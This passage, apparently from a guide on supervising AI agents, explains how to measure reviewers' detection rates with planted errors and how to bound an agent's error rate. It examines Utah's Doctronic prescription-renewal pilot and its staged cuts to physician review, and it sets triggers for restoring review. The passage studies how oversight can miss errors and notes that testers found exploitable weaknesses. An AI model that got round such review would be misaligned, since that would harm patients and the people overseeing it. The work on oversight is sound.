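Suppose the clerk catches all 30 planted errors. Her true miss rate could still be well above zero, because someone who misses 10 per cent would get 30 out of 30 about 4 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible after *n* cases without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n.

| Cases with no failure | The true failure rate is probably below |
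|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 30 raises the limit from about 10 to 15 per cent.

The same formula applies to the agent's own work. If reviewers check 250 of the agent's invoices and find nothing wrong, the agent could still be making as many as 12 serious errors in every 1,000, which is more than the invented agent makes. That limit assumes the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70 per cent, the limit rises to 17 in every 1,000. At that detection rate, reviewers checking 250 invoices from an agent that makes ten errors in 1,000 would find no errors about one time in six. A company therefore has to know its reviewers' detection rate before it can interpret their reports on the agent.

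Planted errors that are too easy to spot inflate that rate. Suppose the clerk catches 95 per cent of crude errors, such as an amount with an extra zero, and 30 per cent of subtle ones, such as a wrong but plausible order. If 24 of the 30 planted errors are crude, she scores 82 per cent on average. If half of the agent's real errors are subtle, her true rate is about 63 per cent. Crude errors are easier to invent, so a test will end up with too many of them unless someone prevents it. The company should copy mistakes the agent has really made and include the confident note the agent would have attached. It should also plant several kinds of error and report a separate rate for each, because thirty versions of a double payment would not measure how well she catches forged emails.

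Planted errors also cover only the mistakes someone thought of. A colleague should occasionally recheck a random set of payments from the original documents to find other kinds of mistakes to plant.

### Protect the staff and the live work

Planted errors are also a form of surveillance, so the company should explain the test beforehand, limit who can see individual results, and not use them in decisions about pay or discipline. Small tests also depend too much on luck to be a fair basis for discipline. The results are more useful for judging the arrangement. If most of the staff miss the same forged email, the company should change the screen.

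Besides blocking planted payments, the company needs someone outside the clerk's team to list every planted case and account for all of them at the end of the day, so that none stays in the live work. The supplier's phone number on a planted invoice should connect to the person running the test, so the clerk can make her usual check without alarming a real supplier. The clerk should treat every suspicious payment as real, since one she dismisses as a test could be a fraud.

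### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. The AI checks her prescription history, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan, and the list of about 190 medicines it can renew excludes controlled substances.

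The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It reduces human review in three stages:

| Stage | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every AI decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
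| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

The sequence is sensible, but the contract leaves gaps. It names benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. None tests whether the physicians would notice a bad renewal. The first stage's 250 patients are spread over 190 medicines, which is little more than one patient per medicine. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's publication Nonalgorithmic, instead describes the first stage as 250 requests in each group of medicines. That would be a much better rule because it would provide evidence for each group.

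About three months in, physicians were still authorising every request, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every order in July.

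The state has also released results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the case to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Physician disagreed | 65 | 87 |
| Total | 720 | 280 |

In the 87 cases, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which wastes time but does little harm. The 65 cases matter more because the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. In stage 3 those renewals would go out without the extra information, though that doesn't mean 65 patients would have come to harm. A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only three to six of these cases.

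Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve the same unsafe renewal. Nonalgorithmic quotes a related point by Jaiswal and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The American College of Physicians also objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

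Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, citing later company data that the Utah radio station KUER published in October. Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the results for the state. The results included 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The rate of such cases would be more than 2 per cent if physicians had reviewed every renewal the AI completed, and higher if they had reviewed fewer. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with physicians and no adverse events.

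The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live, and urged the state to suspend it. The board argued that renewing a prescription is an occasion to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill decision. That is a fair reason to let the first stage continue, but it does not justify moving to the second.

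The state's better argument, made in the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), is that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and that some patients stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with ordinary renewals as well as with an ideal physician. But the memo also concedes that a patient's full record helps most with long-term illness, which is the pilot's main use.

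The same memo is a good example of narrowing an agent's freedom. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The office tightened the rules for particular drugs and left the rest of the pilot running, which is easier to justify than treating all 190 drugs alike.

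Utah has meanwhile widened the programme. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care without human review. One covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Choosing a new drug is a different task from renewing an old one, so Doctronic's results can't count as evidence for the acne pilot.

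A draft state law from November would define review more strictly than the pilot's contract does. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample would not count, nor would checking afterwards, letting an output go ahead unless someone stops it, confirming only that a form is complete, or using a reviewer with too many cases, too little time or too little information. By that definition, the pilot's second and third stages have no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems under a temporary agreement with the state, but it would make clear that they run without meaningful review.

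### When review can shrink

The invented company could use Utah's sequence with stricter rules for moving along it. It should move each kind of invoice through the stages separately, because a good record with regular suppliers doesn't show that the agent can handle new ones. Before reducing review for one kind, the company should measure how often its reviewers catch errors, review enough cases to put an upper bound on the agent's error rate, and run a timed rehearsal that shows someone can still recover a bad payment. It should then get approval for the reduction from the independent manager who approves changes to the gates.

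What counts as enough depends on costs. In the earlier comparison, full review cost less than a targeted sample when the agent made more than about 1.7 serious errors per 1,000 invoices. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, the company would need to review about 2,500 invoices without finding a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below that level. Full review would cover that many invoices in two and a half weeks.

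This standard is strict. An agent that makes one serious error in 1,000 would pass only about 17 per cent of the time, even though it would be good enough for sampling. The company could review more invoices and allow for a few errors, but delay isn't very expensive. In the same comparison, keeping full review too long cost 680 pounds a week, while dropping it too early cost 8,320, so it is reasonable to widen the agent's freedom slowly and narrow it quickly.

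### When review must return

The company should decide in advance what will bring review back, so that nobody has to argue for it while payments are waiting.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The supplier of the agent updates its model, or the company changes its instructions | Reviews the next 300 payments of each kind |
| A new kind of case appears, such as invoices in a foreign currency | Starts that kind at the first stage |
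| The agent gains a new tool or permission | Tests the gates and stop controls again |
| A sample turns up a serious error | Reviews every payment of that kind until someone finds the cause |
| The clerk catches 16 or fewer of the last 30 planted errors | Lowers the agent's payment limit and lengthens the hold |

The first three follow the reasoning of Burugupalli and colleagues, who call for new validation after material changes to an agent's model, prompts, data, tools, permissions or intended use. They would also reuse old evidence only if the system it came from closely matches the new one. But a company can act on an update only if it knows about it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it had at the start. The invented company should require notice of each update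 in its contract and record which version handled each payment. Utah's draft law would similarly make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they run.

The ordinary sample would be slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose the agent pays 600 regular suppliers' invoices a week and the clerk checks 30 of them, or 5 per cent. An update then raises the rate of serious errors to one in 100 payments. If she spots 80 per cent of the errors in the payments she checks, she has about a 21 per cent chance of finding one in any week. On average she would take nearly five weeks to find one, and the agent would make about 28 serious errors in that time. If she instead checked 300 payments straight after the update, she would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At 45 seconds each, those checks would take less than four hours.

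The last row of the table needs a different response. If the clerk normally catches 70 per cent of planted errors, she would catch 16 or fewer out of 30 by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so a score that low deserves attention. But sending her more payments to review would add to her work when she is already missing errors. The company should reduce what the agent can do without her until it knows whether she is overloaded, out of practice or looking at a bad screen.
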